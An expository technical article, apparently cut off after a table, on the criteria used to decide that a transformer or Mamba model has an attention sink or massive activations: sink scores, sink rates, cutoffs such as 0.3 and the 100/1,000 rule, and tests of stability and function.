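# Criteria for deciding that a transformer has an attention sink or another positional role, and that the role is stable

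## Attention sinks, positional roles and what it means to declare one

An attention sink is a token position in a transformer language model that receives a large share of attention from many later tokens, regardless of what the token there means. In most models it is the first position in the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 200 studies of the effect. The attention sink is the best-known example of a positional role, a function that researchers attribute to a token position, an attention head or a neuron because its behaviour depends on position rather than content. Researchers decide whether a role is present by measuring a quantity on some text and comparing it with a cutoff, so a different quantity, text or cutoff may reverse the conclusion.

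### How a transformer computes attention

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Neither block replaces a token's vector. It takes in a rescaled copy and adds its output to the original, a step that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write as

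$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{norm}(h_i))$$

where $h_i$ is the vector on entry to block $i$ and $F_i$ is whatever that block computes. The running vector is the residual stream. Since blocks only ever add to it, a very large number from an early block stays in place until some later block adds its opposite.

An attention block contains a number of heads that work in parallel, typically 32 in a model of this size. From each token's rescaled vector a head computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of every token $j$ and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, which gives a score $s_{ij}$. In a causal model a token may use only itself and what came before, so a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. A function called softmax then turns the remaining scores into attention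 weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the visible tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so each token's weights add up to one. A head therefore cannot give every token a weight of zero, even when nothing earlier in the text helps the prediction. The first token attends only to itself, so its weight on itself is always one.

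Suppose a token can see four positions, with scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, which add up to about 61. Dividing by that sum gives attention weights of about 0.895, 0.045, 0.045 and 0.016, so a modest lead in score gives the first position nearly 90% of the attention.

### The sink and its relatives

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across the effect while trying to run chatbots on text of unlimited length. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. An obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent ones. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B with a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 5,158. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing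 among, so lower is better.) Keeping the first four tokens of the book plus the latest 1,020, in a cache of the same size, lowered perplexity to 5.40. They called this method StreamingLLM.

The four-position example shows why losing one token can do so much damage. Deleting the position with score 4 reduces the denominator from 61 to 6.4. The other three weights rise to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, more than nine times their original values, and the head outputs a mixture that the later layers never received in training.

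Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks and got a perplexity of 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens, so the tokens' position mattered more than their content. They also mapped the average attention scores in Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each, and found that beyond the bottom two layers, the first token drew heavy attention across layers and heads. The maps are weaker evidence than the perplexities because they come from very short sentences and the reader judges them by eye.

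They explain this by the rule that a head's attention weights must sum to one. Attention a head has no use for must therefore go somewhere, and the first token is the one position every later token can see. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the first author's account from August 2025, traces the name to graph theory, where a sink is a node with arrows coming in and none going out. It also cites OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which add a trainable number to each head's softmax. That number takes up part of the total, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than one.

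A second effect appears in the residual stream. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and looked at the roughly 40,000 numbers that a middle layer produced. At most four stood out, the largest around 2,000 against a median of about 0.2. These are massive activations, coordinates of a token's residual-stream vector that are far larger than the rest (the paper's working rule is a magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median). In this model they occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break, and the deeper layers concentrate their attention on those same tokens. Shangwen Sun and colleagues (2026) tried almost every vocabulary item in the first position of seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98% of the items developed a massive activation there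 but rarely did so at later positions, so position largely overrides content in this case.

Heads and neurons can have positional roles too. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) described heads in translation models that nearly always attend to the neighbouring word. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found feed-forward neurons in Meta's OPT models that activate only within certain ranges of positions, whether the input is encyclopedia text, mathematics or code.

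### Four choices behind every verdict

An attention sink seems to need a definition based on measurement rather than on its cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) isolates a circuit that produces the sink in that model, but reports that other models have sinks even though they lack one or another of the circuit's components. Anyone defining a sink must therefore choose what to measure, how to average it, where to put the cutoff and which text to use.

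Sinks are usually identified by attention weight, but other quantities can be used. Xiao and colleagues' maps show the scores before softmax, which can give a different impression. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the scores of the sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B are only slightly positive. Those tokens take most of the weight because many of the other scores are negative. Su and colleagues' definition also requires a sink to carry little information, because a token that matters should receive high attention. That seems right as a concept, but their formula contains only attention, so a first word that mattered to everything after it would also qualify as a sink.

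Criteria that look alike can differ in how they average attention weights. One head produces a triangle of weights for each prompt, and a model can have a thousand heads. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) compute a head's sink score by averaging the weight that the first token receives from itself and all later tokens. The sink rate is the share of all the model's heads whose score exceeds a cutoff. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) average only over tokens from position 16 onward (counting from zero). They assess each layer separately and count it as having a sink when at least half of its heads exceed the cutoff.

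Whether a layer meets a sink criterion can depend on whether the cutoff is applied to the mean score over heads or to each head before counting. If a layer has eight heads, three with a sink score of 0.8 and five with 0.05, the mean is 0.33, which passes a cutoff of 0.3. But only three heads exceed 0.3, so the layer fails a rule that requires half the heads to do so. If five heads instead score 0.35 and three score 0.05, the mean is 0.24, which fails the cutoff, but the layer passes the half-the-heads rule.

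Gu and colleagues and Yang and Song both use a cutoff of 0.3. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value; they wanted a strict one that was not very sensitive to prompt length. Su and colleagues give a different type of rule, in which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than τ times the average total. One earlier study set τ to 1,000. Whether any token can meet that threshold depends on the length of the prompt. In a prompt of $L$ tokens, the attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the average total received is 1 and no token can receive more than $L$. Taken literally, the rule with τ = 1,000 therefore cannot find a sink in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer, however uneven the attention. At 2,048 tokens, it requires an average weight above about 0.49.

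The result also depends on the text used. Xiao and colleagues drew their attention maps from sentences of 16 tokens, Gu and colleagues used 100 sequences of 64, and Mingjie Sun and colleagues located massive activations in sequences of 4,096. Short prompts alone raise the first token's average attention, because early tokens have few other tokens to attend to. LLaMA2-7B has four massive activations on most text but only two on text without a period or a line break, so a count of its special tokens depends partly on punctuation.

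### Present, stable, functional

A role is *present* when the criterion is met on the text the researcher used. This is the weakest of three claims that papers often conflate, and it depends on all four choices.

A role is *stable* when it still meets the criterion under stated changes, such as a longer prompt, a different subject, another layer or a new training run. The changes need to be stated because stability under one is little evidence of stability under another. Gu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B has a sink in nearly every head on ordinary text and in most heads on random tokens, but in none when the text is a single repeated token. A researcher who tested only random tokens might have concluded that the sink doesn't depend on content.

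A role is *functional* when removing it changes what the model does. Establishing this takes an intervention, not just measurements of attention. Mingjie Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity went to infinity, and average accuracy on a set of question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. But when they set the massive activations to their average values, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was unchanged to within a few hundredths of a point. So the model depends on these activations being present but makes no detectable use of how they vary from one text to another. Someone who had run only the zeroing test could easily have concluded that they carry information about the text.

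How much a role matters also differs between models. When Xiao and colleagues dropped the first four tokens from the cache and kept only recent ones, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,360. Falcon-7B, tested with a smaller cache, also got worse, but far less so, going from 12.12 to 17.90.

It also matters whether a sink is removed during or after training. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with a gate that can reduce the attention output depending on the current token's vector. The sink rate was 46.0% in the ordinary model and 4.5% in one with a separate gate for each channel, with perplexities of 10.1 and 10.0 respectively. A language model evidently does not need sinks to predict text well. This is compatible with the StreamingLLM result, because a model trained with a sink can depend on it even if a differently built model would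 not need one. "Functional" therefore has to mean functional in a given trained model, unless the experimenter has retrained.

Pruning falls between the two kinds of test. Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed heads from the encoder of an English–Russian translation model while continuing to train the rest. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard translation score, by 0.15 points, and the heads with clear positional or syntactic roles were among the last removed. This supports the view that the positional label describes a head's function, although the surviving heads may have adapted during the continued training.

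Engineers use these judgments to decide which tokens must stay in the cache and which activations need special handling during quantization, which stores a model's numbers at low precision to save memory. Researchers use them to compare architectures, and a claim that a new design "removes the sink" is only as reliable as the criterion used to identify the sink in the old design.

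## The sink rate and its cutoff

The sink rate of Gu and colleagues summarizes all the attention weights that a model produces on a prompt as one percentage. Later papers have adopted it, usually with the original cutoff of 0.3, and one has applied it to an architecture that has no attention weights. How informative the percentage is depends on how the scores of the model's heads are spread around the cutoff, which can't be determined from the percentage alone.

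### From weights to a percentage

Take one prompt of $T$ tokens and one head, head $h$ in layer $l$. Written for any position $k$, the sink score is

$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{A_{k,k}^{l,h} + A_{k+1,k}^{l,h} + \cdots + A_{T,k}^{l,h}}{T-k+1}$$

The sum starts with position $k$'s attention weight on itself because earlier tokens cannot attend to $k$. The number of tokens that can is $T-k+1$. The first position's weight on itself is always one, so its score lies between $1/T$ and 1.

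The sink rate counts a head as 1 if its score exceeds the cutoff ε and as 0 otherwise, and averages over all $H$ heads in all $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\left[\alpha_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\right]$$

Gu and colleagues then average the rate over 100 prompts. Their small test models have 10 layers of 8 heads, and the standard version has a sink rate of 18.18%, or about 14.5 of the 80 heads. Because this is not a whole number, they must compare scores with ε separately for each prompt, with some heads passing on one prompt and failing on another. A head that scores 0.31 on half the prompts and 0.29 on the rest adds half a head to the count. If they had averaged its scores first, the head would have added nothing, because the average of 0.30 does not exceed the cutoff.

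The position $k$ is easy to overlook because nearly everyone reports $k=1$. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each head a trainable key that belongs to no token and has a zero value vector. The first token's sink rate fell from 18.18% to 0.00%, and the rate for the extra key was 73.34%. The sink had moved and grown, which the first token's rate alone would not show. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still draw substantial attention even though the model has a trainable sink parameter, so neither one accounts for all of the head's unneeded attention. The paper suggests looking for any component that combines a high attention weight with a small value vector.

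Scanning every position for a high score would make a head that mostly attends to the current token appear to have a sink at the end of every prompt. This is because the last token's score is an average of only one number, its attention weight on itself.

### Why 0.3, and why 64 tokens

To choose a cutoff, Gu and colleagues plotted the first token's sink rate against prompt length for several values of ε. The rate tends to fall as prompts get longer, especially at high cutoffs. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because short prompts inflate the first token's average. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and the rate stayed fairly steady there, but they don't claim a principled basis for it. They still recommend using a fixed prompt length when comparing sink rates, and they used 64 tokens in their own comparisons.

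Their choice of ε is probably better justified than they claim. If lengthening a prompt lowers scores gradually, the heads that drop out of the count are those that scored just above the cutoff. A rate that barely changes with length therefore suggests that few heads score in that range. Choosing ε to keep the rate steady tends to put the cutoff where scores are sparse, which is where it should be. However, this evidence covers only the models in the plot, and another architecture or a much smaller model may have many heads that score near 0.3.

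In the large open models tested, nearly every head passes the cutoff. On ordinary text the sink rate is 99.02% for LLaMA3-8B, 97.49% for Mistral-7B and 92.47% for LLaMA2-7B, while the older GPT2-XL is at 77.00%. These rates show that sinks are widespread in these models, but they are a poor basis for ranking the models, because one whose heads all scored 0.4 would get the same 100% as one whose heads all scored 0.9.

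### A ranking that reverses

Suppose model A has four heads with sink scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, and model B has four heads that each score 0.35.

| Cutoff ε | Sink rate of A | Sink rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |

At a cutoff of 0.3, B appears to have a more widespread sink than A. At 0.4, B appears to have no sink, while A's rate is unchanged.

A's rate stays at 50% for every cutoff from 0.05 to just below 0.95, because none of its heads score in between. B's rate depends only on which side of 0.35 the cutoff falls. Moving the cutoff changes the rate by the share of heads that score between the old and new values, so the rate is robust only when few heads score near the cutoff. Readers can't tell how many do from the rate alone, so a paper that reports a sink rate should also show the distribution of scores.

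One way to show it is to plot the sink rate for every cutoff from 0 to 1. Model A has more of a sink than model B at every cutoff only if A's curve never drops below B's. In the example B's curve is higher between 0.05 and 0.35 and A's is higher from there to 0.95, so the question "which model has more sinks?" has no answer until someone says how strong a sink has to be. The area under the curve is useful too. A head with score α adds to the count at every cutoff below α and at none above it, so

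$$\int_0^1 \mathrm{Sink}_1^{\epsilon}\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\alpha_1^{l,h}$$

In words, the mean sink score equals the sink rate averaged over all possible cutoffs. It is 0.50 for A and 0.35 for B.

Gu and colleagues publish the underlying scores as maps of every layer and head for six families of transformer and for Jamba, a hybrid model. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) repeats its main comparisons at cutoffs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and reports the same overall trends at each.

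The distribution of scores across heads matters most for small models, where a few heads can change the sink rate substantially. In the 80-head test model, each head accounts for 1.25 percentage points. When Gu and colleagues replaced SwiGLU, the activation function in the model's feed-forward blocks, with the closely related ReGLU, the sink rate fell from 18.18% to 13.88%, a difference of about three and a half heads. They conclude that this choice does not affect whether sinks emerge. That seems right, but the two rates do not show whether those heads lost their sinks altogether or only fell just below the cutoff, for example from 0.31 to 0.29.

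Comparing models with different numbers of heads is even harder, because the rate is a percentage of all heads. With one head in each of the 10 layers, the rate was 19.50%, or about two heads. With four heads per layer, it was 10.68%, or about four heads. The percentage nearly halved while the number of heads with a sink roughly doubled, so a reader could fairly call the change a decrease or an increase.

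Shangwen Sun and colleagues varied the dimension of each head (the length of its query and key vectors) from 8 to 128 and found that the share of heads with a sink rose with each increase. The size of the massive activations also rose. Measuring that size doesn't require an attention cutoff, so the trend is unlikely to be an artifact of the cutoff they chose.

### Other yardsticks

The simplest alternative to a cutoff is to report the score itself. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does this for image models. It averages the attention weight that each position receives over a chosen set of queries, and takes the position with the highest average as the head's strongest sink. Searching all positions matters because the sink in these models has no fixed place. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two families of image model, the sink is a special summary token in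 the early layers and an ordinary image patch in the later ones. A sink rate for the first position alone would show the sink fading with depth, because it would miss the move to another position.

A continuous score also preserves differences that may matter. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks protect a model against over-mixing, in which information from different tokens blends together as it passes through the layers. If so, the important quantity is the attention a head gives to everything except the sink. That is 5% for a head that scores 0.95 and 65% for one that scores 0.35, a thirteenfold difference that is lost when a cutoff of 0.3 puts both heads in the same category.

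But a mean over heads also loses information, because it doesn't show how the scores vary from head to head. Model A would have the same mean of 0.50 if all four heads scored 0.50, though it would be a very different model. The mean measures how much attention goes to the position, while the rate measures how many heads send a lot of it there. Both are reasonable things to measure, and the score distribution shows them together.

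Some researchers keep a cutoff but measure attention in multiples of an even share. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, defines a sink as an image token that receives more than 100 times an even share and lies outside the target, the part of the image that the question is about. Excluding the target is sensible because its tokens are relevant to the question. The multiple is harder to interpret because the attention weight it represents depends on the number of image tokens. The cutoff is a weight of 0.3 with 333 image tokens and 0.1 with 1,000, and no token can exceed it when there are 100 or fewer.

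The paper treats its own cutoff as arbitrary and checks the result against a second detector, which uses cosine similarity with an adjustable threshold. In the model families with full attention, the detector finds every attention-defined sink at any threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. It also flags some tokens below the 100-times cutoff, which the paper regards as sinks that the cutoff happened to exclude. The exception is Gemma-4, where more than half of the flagged tokens are not attention-defined sinks at any threshold, and above 0.7 the detector begins to miss some that are. Sweeping the threshold is more informative than defending a single value because it shows where the choice makes no difference and which model is an exception.

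*ASAP* (2026), a method for discarding image tokens to save computation, adds up the attention that a token receives from all the others and applies a cutoff of 7 or 8. An even spread gives every token a total of 1, so this cutoff is also a multiple of the uniform share. *ASAP* argues that the cutoff measures concentration and not sequence length. That is true of the multiple, but the average weight needed to reach it falls as the sequence gets longer. In an image of 200 tokens, a total of 7 is an average weight of 0.035. A token can therefore be a clear sink for *ASAP* and still fall far short of Gu and colleagues' cutoff of 0.3, which would require a total of 60.

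Averages can also differ in which tokens' attention they include. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025), which also studies models for images and text, lists average attention weight as one of three possible measures of a sink, each with a preset threshold. The average includes only attention from output tokens, so an image token could qualify as a sink because the model attends to it while writing its answer, even if no other prompt token attends to it.

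### A definition in which a small ε is strict

Fesser and colleagues also give a formal definition with an ε in it, and there the symbol works the other way round. Position $s$ is an ε-sink for a set of queries if every query in the set gives it at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention:

$$A_{is} \ge 1-\epsilon \quad \text{for all } i \in \mathcal{I}$$

In the ε-sink definition, ε is the most attention that any query may give to positions other than the sink. A perfect sink has ε = 0, and raising ε relaxes the definition, whereas raising ε in the sink rate makes the test stricter. Values of ε are therefore not interchangeable between the two papers. At ε = 0.3, the sink rate requires an average weight above 0.3, while the ε-sink definition requires at least 0.7 from every query.

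Requiring every query to give a position high attention is much stricter than requiring a high average. Suppose 63 of 64 queries give a position 0.95 of their attention and the last gives it 0.10. The average is 0.94, which passes any cutoff in common use. But the position is an ε-sink for all 64 queries only if ε is at least 0.9, which is a very weak requirement. Fesser and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the sink relative to a chosen set of queries, because the heads they consider use the sink for some tokens and do useful computation for others. However, someone has to choose the set, and leaving out the queries that ignore the sink makes the condition easy to meet.

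The table compares these rules by the average weight a token must receive under each. The value of 0.3 for the ε-sink definition is illustrative.

| Rule | Cutoff | Average weight needed among 64 tokens | Among 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink score (Gu and colleagues) | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total attention (*ASAP*) | 7 | 0.11 | 0.007 |
| Multiple of an even share (*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*) | 100 | impossible | 0.10 |
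| ε-sink for all queries (Fesser and colleagues) | ε = 0.3 | at least 0.70 | at least 0.70 |

The strict definition is useful for proofs. Fesser and colleagues want to know when a head that outputs almost nothing must have a sink with an almost empty value vector. Let $V_{\max}$ be the length of the longest value vector and δ the greatest length of the head's output for these queries. Tokens other than the sink share at most ε of the attention, so together they contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. The sink's own contribution then cannot be longer than $\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}$, or the rest could not cancel it. Dividing by the sink's weight, which is at least $1-\epsilon$, gives

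$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.05, the sink's value vector can be at most about 5% as long as the longest one. If a position receives only 0.3 from each query, so that ε = 0.7, the bound becomes 2.3 times $V_{\max}$, which rules out nothing because no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The bound is informative only when every query gives the sink more than half of its attention. This is a reason to use one half as a threshold, but only for deciding whether a silent head must have an empty sink. A head that just passes the usual cutoff of 0.3 falls well short of one half.

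Even a perfect score doesn't determine the sink's role. In the largest DINOv2 model, Fesser and colleagues found sinks with similar attention patterns but different value vectors. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while others had ordinary value vectors that added much the same update to every token.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) classify heads without a cutoff in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*. They multiply each token's value vector by its attention weight, find which position contributes most, and classify the head by the position that most often ranks first. Retriever heads draw mainly on the current token and Mixer heads on the sink, while Reset heads have no main source. Retrievers are the smallest group in every LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral model they tested, at 5.8% to 17.2% of heads. Mixers are the largest group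 in some architectures and Resets in others. Switching between two text collections changed these shares by less than five percentage points.

This test is harder for a sink to pass than it first appears, because it weights attention by the length of the value vector. In the five models whose value vectors were measured, the sink's was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary one. At a ratio of 0.1, a head that gives the first token 0.35 of its attention and some content word 0.05 gets contributions of 0.035 and 0.05, so the content word wins. All of model B's heads could therefore pass the 0.3 cutoff without any being a Mixer. Even without the cutoff, a small difference can decide the result, since the position that wins most often may do so by a narrow margin.

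### Carrying 0.3 over to Mamba

Mamba is a language-model architecture that has no attention. Each layer carries a state of fixed size along the text, updates it at every token and reads its output from it. Substituting each update into the next expresses the output for token $l$ as a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) treats these weights as a hidden attention matrix. There is one matrix for each channel, that is, for each coordinate of the vectors that the layer processes. As Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, write it, the coefficient that channel $d$ assigns to an earlier token $j$ is

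$$A_{d,lj} = \left(x_l^\top S_{BC}\,x_j\right)\,\Delta_d(x_j)\,\exp\Big(-a_d\sum_{k=j+1}^{l}\Delta_d(x_k)\Big)$$

The first factor measures how well the two tokens match, like the product of a query and a key, and can be negative. The second is a positive step size that controls how strongly token $j$ enters the state. The last is a decay between 0 and 1, which shrinks as more tokens come between $j$ and $l$.

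The coefficients in this formula need not sum to one. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) notes that softmax attention divides by a total, where Mamba instead has a decay over time. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) notes that Mamba-2, a later version, cannot use softmax-style normalisation because its queries and keys are not necessarily positive, so the total might be zero or negative.

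Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless kept ε = 0.3. They ran Falcon-Mamba-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 170 samples of 16 tokens. They treated each channel as equivalent to a head and sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. The first token's sink rate rose with depth and was highest in the final layers. They present this as the first observation of an attention sink in a state-space model, the class that includes Mamba.

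The paper's formula for the sink score averages the raw hidden attention coefficients, and the paper mentions softmax only for the attention maps that accompany the scores. It also describes the original metric as computed from attention logits, the values before softmax, but Gu and colleagues average the weights after softmax. A score of 0.3 in a transformer means 30% of the available attention, whereas the same score from a raw Mamba matrix can only be judged large or small relative to the other coefficients.

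Suppose token 16 has a coefficient of 0.5 for the first token and 0.01 for each of the other fifteen, itself included. The first token's raw score is 0.5, which is above the cutoff, and its share of the total is 0.77. Applying softmax to the coefficients gives it 0.10, because softmax treats them as logits, and logits this close together produce nearly equal outputs. If all sixteen coefficients were divided by ten, the first token's share would still be 0.77, but its raw score would drop to 0.05, below the cutoff. The overall scale is also partly arbitrary. In the layer as Nguyen and colleagues write it, multiplying the matrix that reads out the state by ten and dividing the weights that receive the output by ten would make every raw sink score ten times higher without changing what the model computes.

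So the 0.3 cutoff does not have a constant meaning. The rise with depth in the number of channels above it is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a general growth in the coefficients would push more channels over the cutoff even if the first token's share stayed constant. Comparing positions within a layer gives better evidence, because they share the same scale. In that comparison, Nguyen and colleagues found that the first token scored higher than any other. This supports some concentration on the first token, especially as the decay works against early tokens.

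The sink rate also now counts channels instead of heads. Each transformer head learns its own queries and keys. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* notes that the matrices within a Mamba layer follow a common pattern and differ between channels only through the step size and the decay. The match between two tokens, including its sign, is the same in every channel of a layer. Channels in one layer are therefore likely to pass or fail together, so 200 of them are much weaker evidence than 200 separate heads.

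The theory in the paper does not settle the matter, because it describes where the tokens' vectors end up rather than how large a coefficient the first token receives. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in a simplified, continuous version of Mamba, under certain conditions on the weights, every later token's vector converges to the first token's vector or its opposite from nearly all starting points. If all the vectors became identical, the match and the step size would be the same for every pair, and only the decay would differ. The first token would then have the smallest coefficient, because it is the furthest away. Something that this limiting case leaves out must therefore give the first token the highest score in Falcon-Mamba-7B.

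Gu and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they trained transformers without normalised attention. They instead computed proxy weights by dividing each coefficient by its row's total, using absolute values where coefficients could be negative. This discards the sign, so a token that the layer subtracts counts as much as one that it adds, but the 0.3 cutoff again represents a share of the row's total. By this measure, a 1-billion-parameter model with unnormalised sigmoid attention had a sink rate of 2.46%, compared with 45.11% for its softmax counterpart. They took this as evidence that sinks stem at least partly from the rule that attention weights must sum to one.

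A real sink in Mamba, which has no such rule, would show that a model can develop one without it. The published rates don't establish whether Mamba has one, because one paper applies the 0.3 cutoff to shares and the other applies it to raw coefficients. Recomputing the Mamba scores with the proxy weights would make the rates comparable if the prompts were also longer, since at 16 tokens evenly spread attention already gives the first position a score of 0.21.

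## Cutoffs on the size of activations

Massive activations offer a way to find sink tokens without using attention weights, which is convenient because fast attention software does not store the full table of weights. The usual cutoff is the 100/1,000 rule of Mingjie Sun and colleagues, under which an activation $x$ in a layer's output $h$ is massive if

$$|x| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad |x| \ge 1000 \cdot \mathrm{median}(|h|)$$

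They call this definition loose, and their wording is "at least or around" 1,000 times the median. An activation must meet both conditions, so the threshold is the larger of 100 and 1,000 times the median. The 100 matters only when the median is below 0.1. In the three models for which they give values, the median is between 0.2 and 0.4, so the 100 has no effect.

The five largest activations they list for LLaMA2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, with a median of 0.2. They count four massive activations in this model. The fifth value is well over 100 but only about 785 times the median, so they apparently don't count that ratio as "around 1,000". This is uncertain because a median rounded to 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which puts the fifth ratio between about 630 and 1,050.

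### Which median

In the original rule, $h$ is the whole output of a layer, so the median covers every coordinate of every token. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, and Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, use the same median. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, take the median over only the coordinates of the token that contains the large value, and attribute this version to Sun and colleagues. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) refers only to "the median activation magnitude", which could mean either.

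Whether an activation passes can depend on whether it is compared with the median of the whole layer or of its own token. Suppose a layer holds 100 tokens, and 99 of them have coordinates with a median magnitude of 0.2. The remaining token has one coordinate of 800, and its other coordinates have a median magnitude of 2. The layer's median is still about 0.2, so the large activation is about 4,000 times the layer's median and passes. It is only 400 times its own token's median, so it fails under that comparison.

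A cutoff can be set relative to the token's own median or the layer's median, and each has an advantage. The token's own median better reflects what the next block receives, because a transformer normalises each token separately and so passes on only the proportions within its vector. Sun and colleagues found that after this step, the two special tokens in LLaMA2-7B have vectors with two distinct non-zero elements and almost nothing else. The layer's median also captures how large the token's vector is compared with its neighbours, which matters because a later block that adds an output of ordinary size barely changes a very long vector.

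### Rescaling the residual stream

The absolute cutoff of 100 has a more basic problem, which follows from the normalisation step. Most recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, write coordinate $j$ of the result as

$$n(j) = \frac{w_j\,x(j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x(k)^2 + \epsilon}}$$

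where $d$ is the number of coordinates, the $w_j$ are trained multipliers called gains, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant (unrelated to the attention cutoff). If every coordinate of $x$ becomes ten times larger, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, and $n(j)$ stays the same apart from the effect of $\epsilon$.

Now take a trained model and multiply by ten its token embeddings and the last weight matrix of every block, the one that writes into the residual stream. The first block receives the same normalised input as before and makes the same computation, but its output is ten times larger. The vector entering the second block is therefore ten times the original, and the same holds all the way up. The final normalisation removes the factor before the model predicts the next token. (To make this exact, $\epsilon$ has to grow by a factor of 100, and a model that reuses its embedding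 matrix to score the next token needs its final gains divided by ten.)

The rescaling makes every number in the residual stream ten times larger but leaves every prediction and attention weight unchanged. If the original model has a peak of 80 and a median of 0.05, it fails the rule because its peak is below 100. The rescaled model has a peak of 800 and a median of 0.5, so it passes, even though the ratio of peak to median is 1,600 in both models.

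Absolute size does matter for number formats, although 100 has no special significance there either. Owen and colleagues describe how activations in Google's Gemma 3 models exceeded about 65,500, the largest value that the 16-bit format float16 can represent, and became infinite.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues object to the cutoff of 100 on different grounds. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that the smallest model had a few clearly dominant activations that never reached 100. The rescaling argument is a stronger reason to drop the cutoff. Even without it, though, the smallest model would still not qualify, because its largest activation is only 83 times the median, compared with 2,350 times for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 times for the largest.

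A ratio of 83 is still large. If activations were normally distributed, the largest magnitude among 40,000 would be about six times the median, and the largest among 17 million about eight times. Trained networks have heavier tails, so this is a weak baseline, but it suggests that a model with a ratio far below 1,000 can still have real outliers. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues therefore track the ratio without a cutoff. This works well for comparing model sizes or stages of training, but it can't settle whether a particular model has massive activations, because every model has a largest activation.

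Both parts of the rule mattered when Owen and colleagues tried to prevent massive activations during training. They trained several versions of a LLaMA-style model with about a billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. One version gave each attention head an extra trainable key and value (KV bias). Another used target variance rescaling (TVR), which controls the spread of the weights during training. A third replaced normalisation with a squashing function, dynamic tanh (DyT). The ratios below are the reported peaks divided by the reported medians.

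| Version | Peak | Median | Ratio | Massive activations, according to Owen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | present |
| KV bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | present |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | partly mitigated |
| KV bias and TVR | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | removed |
| DyT | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | removed |

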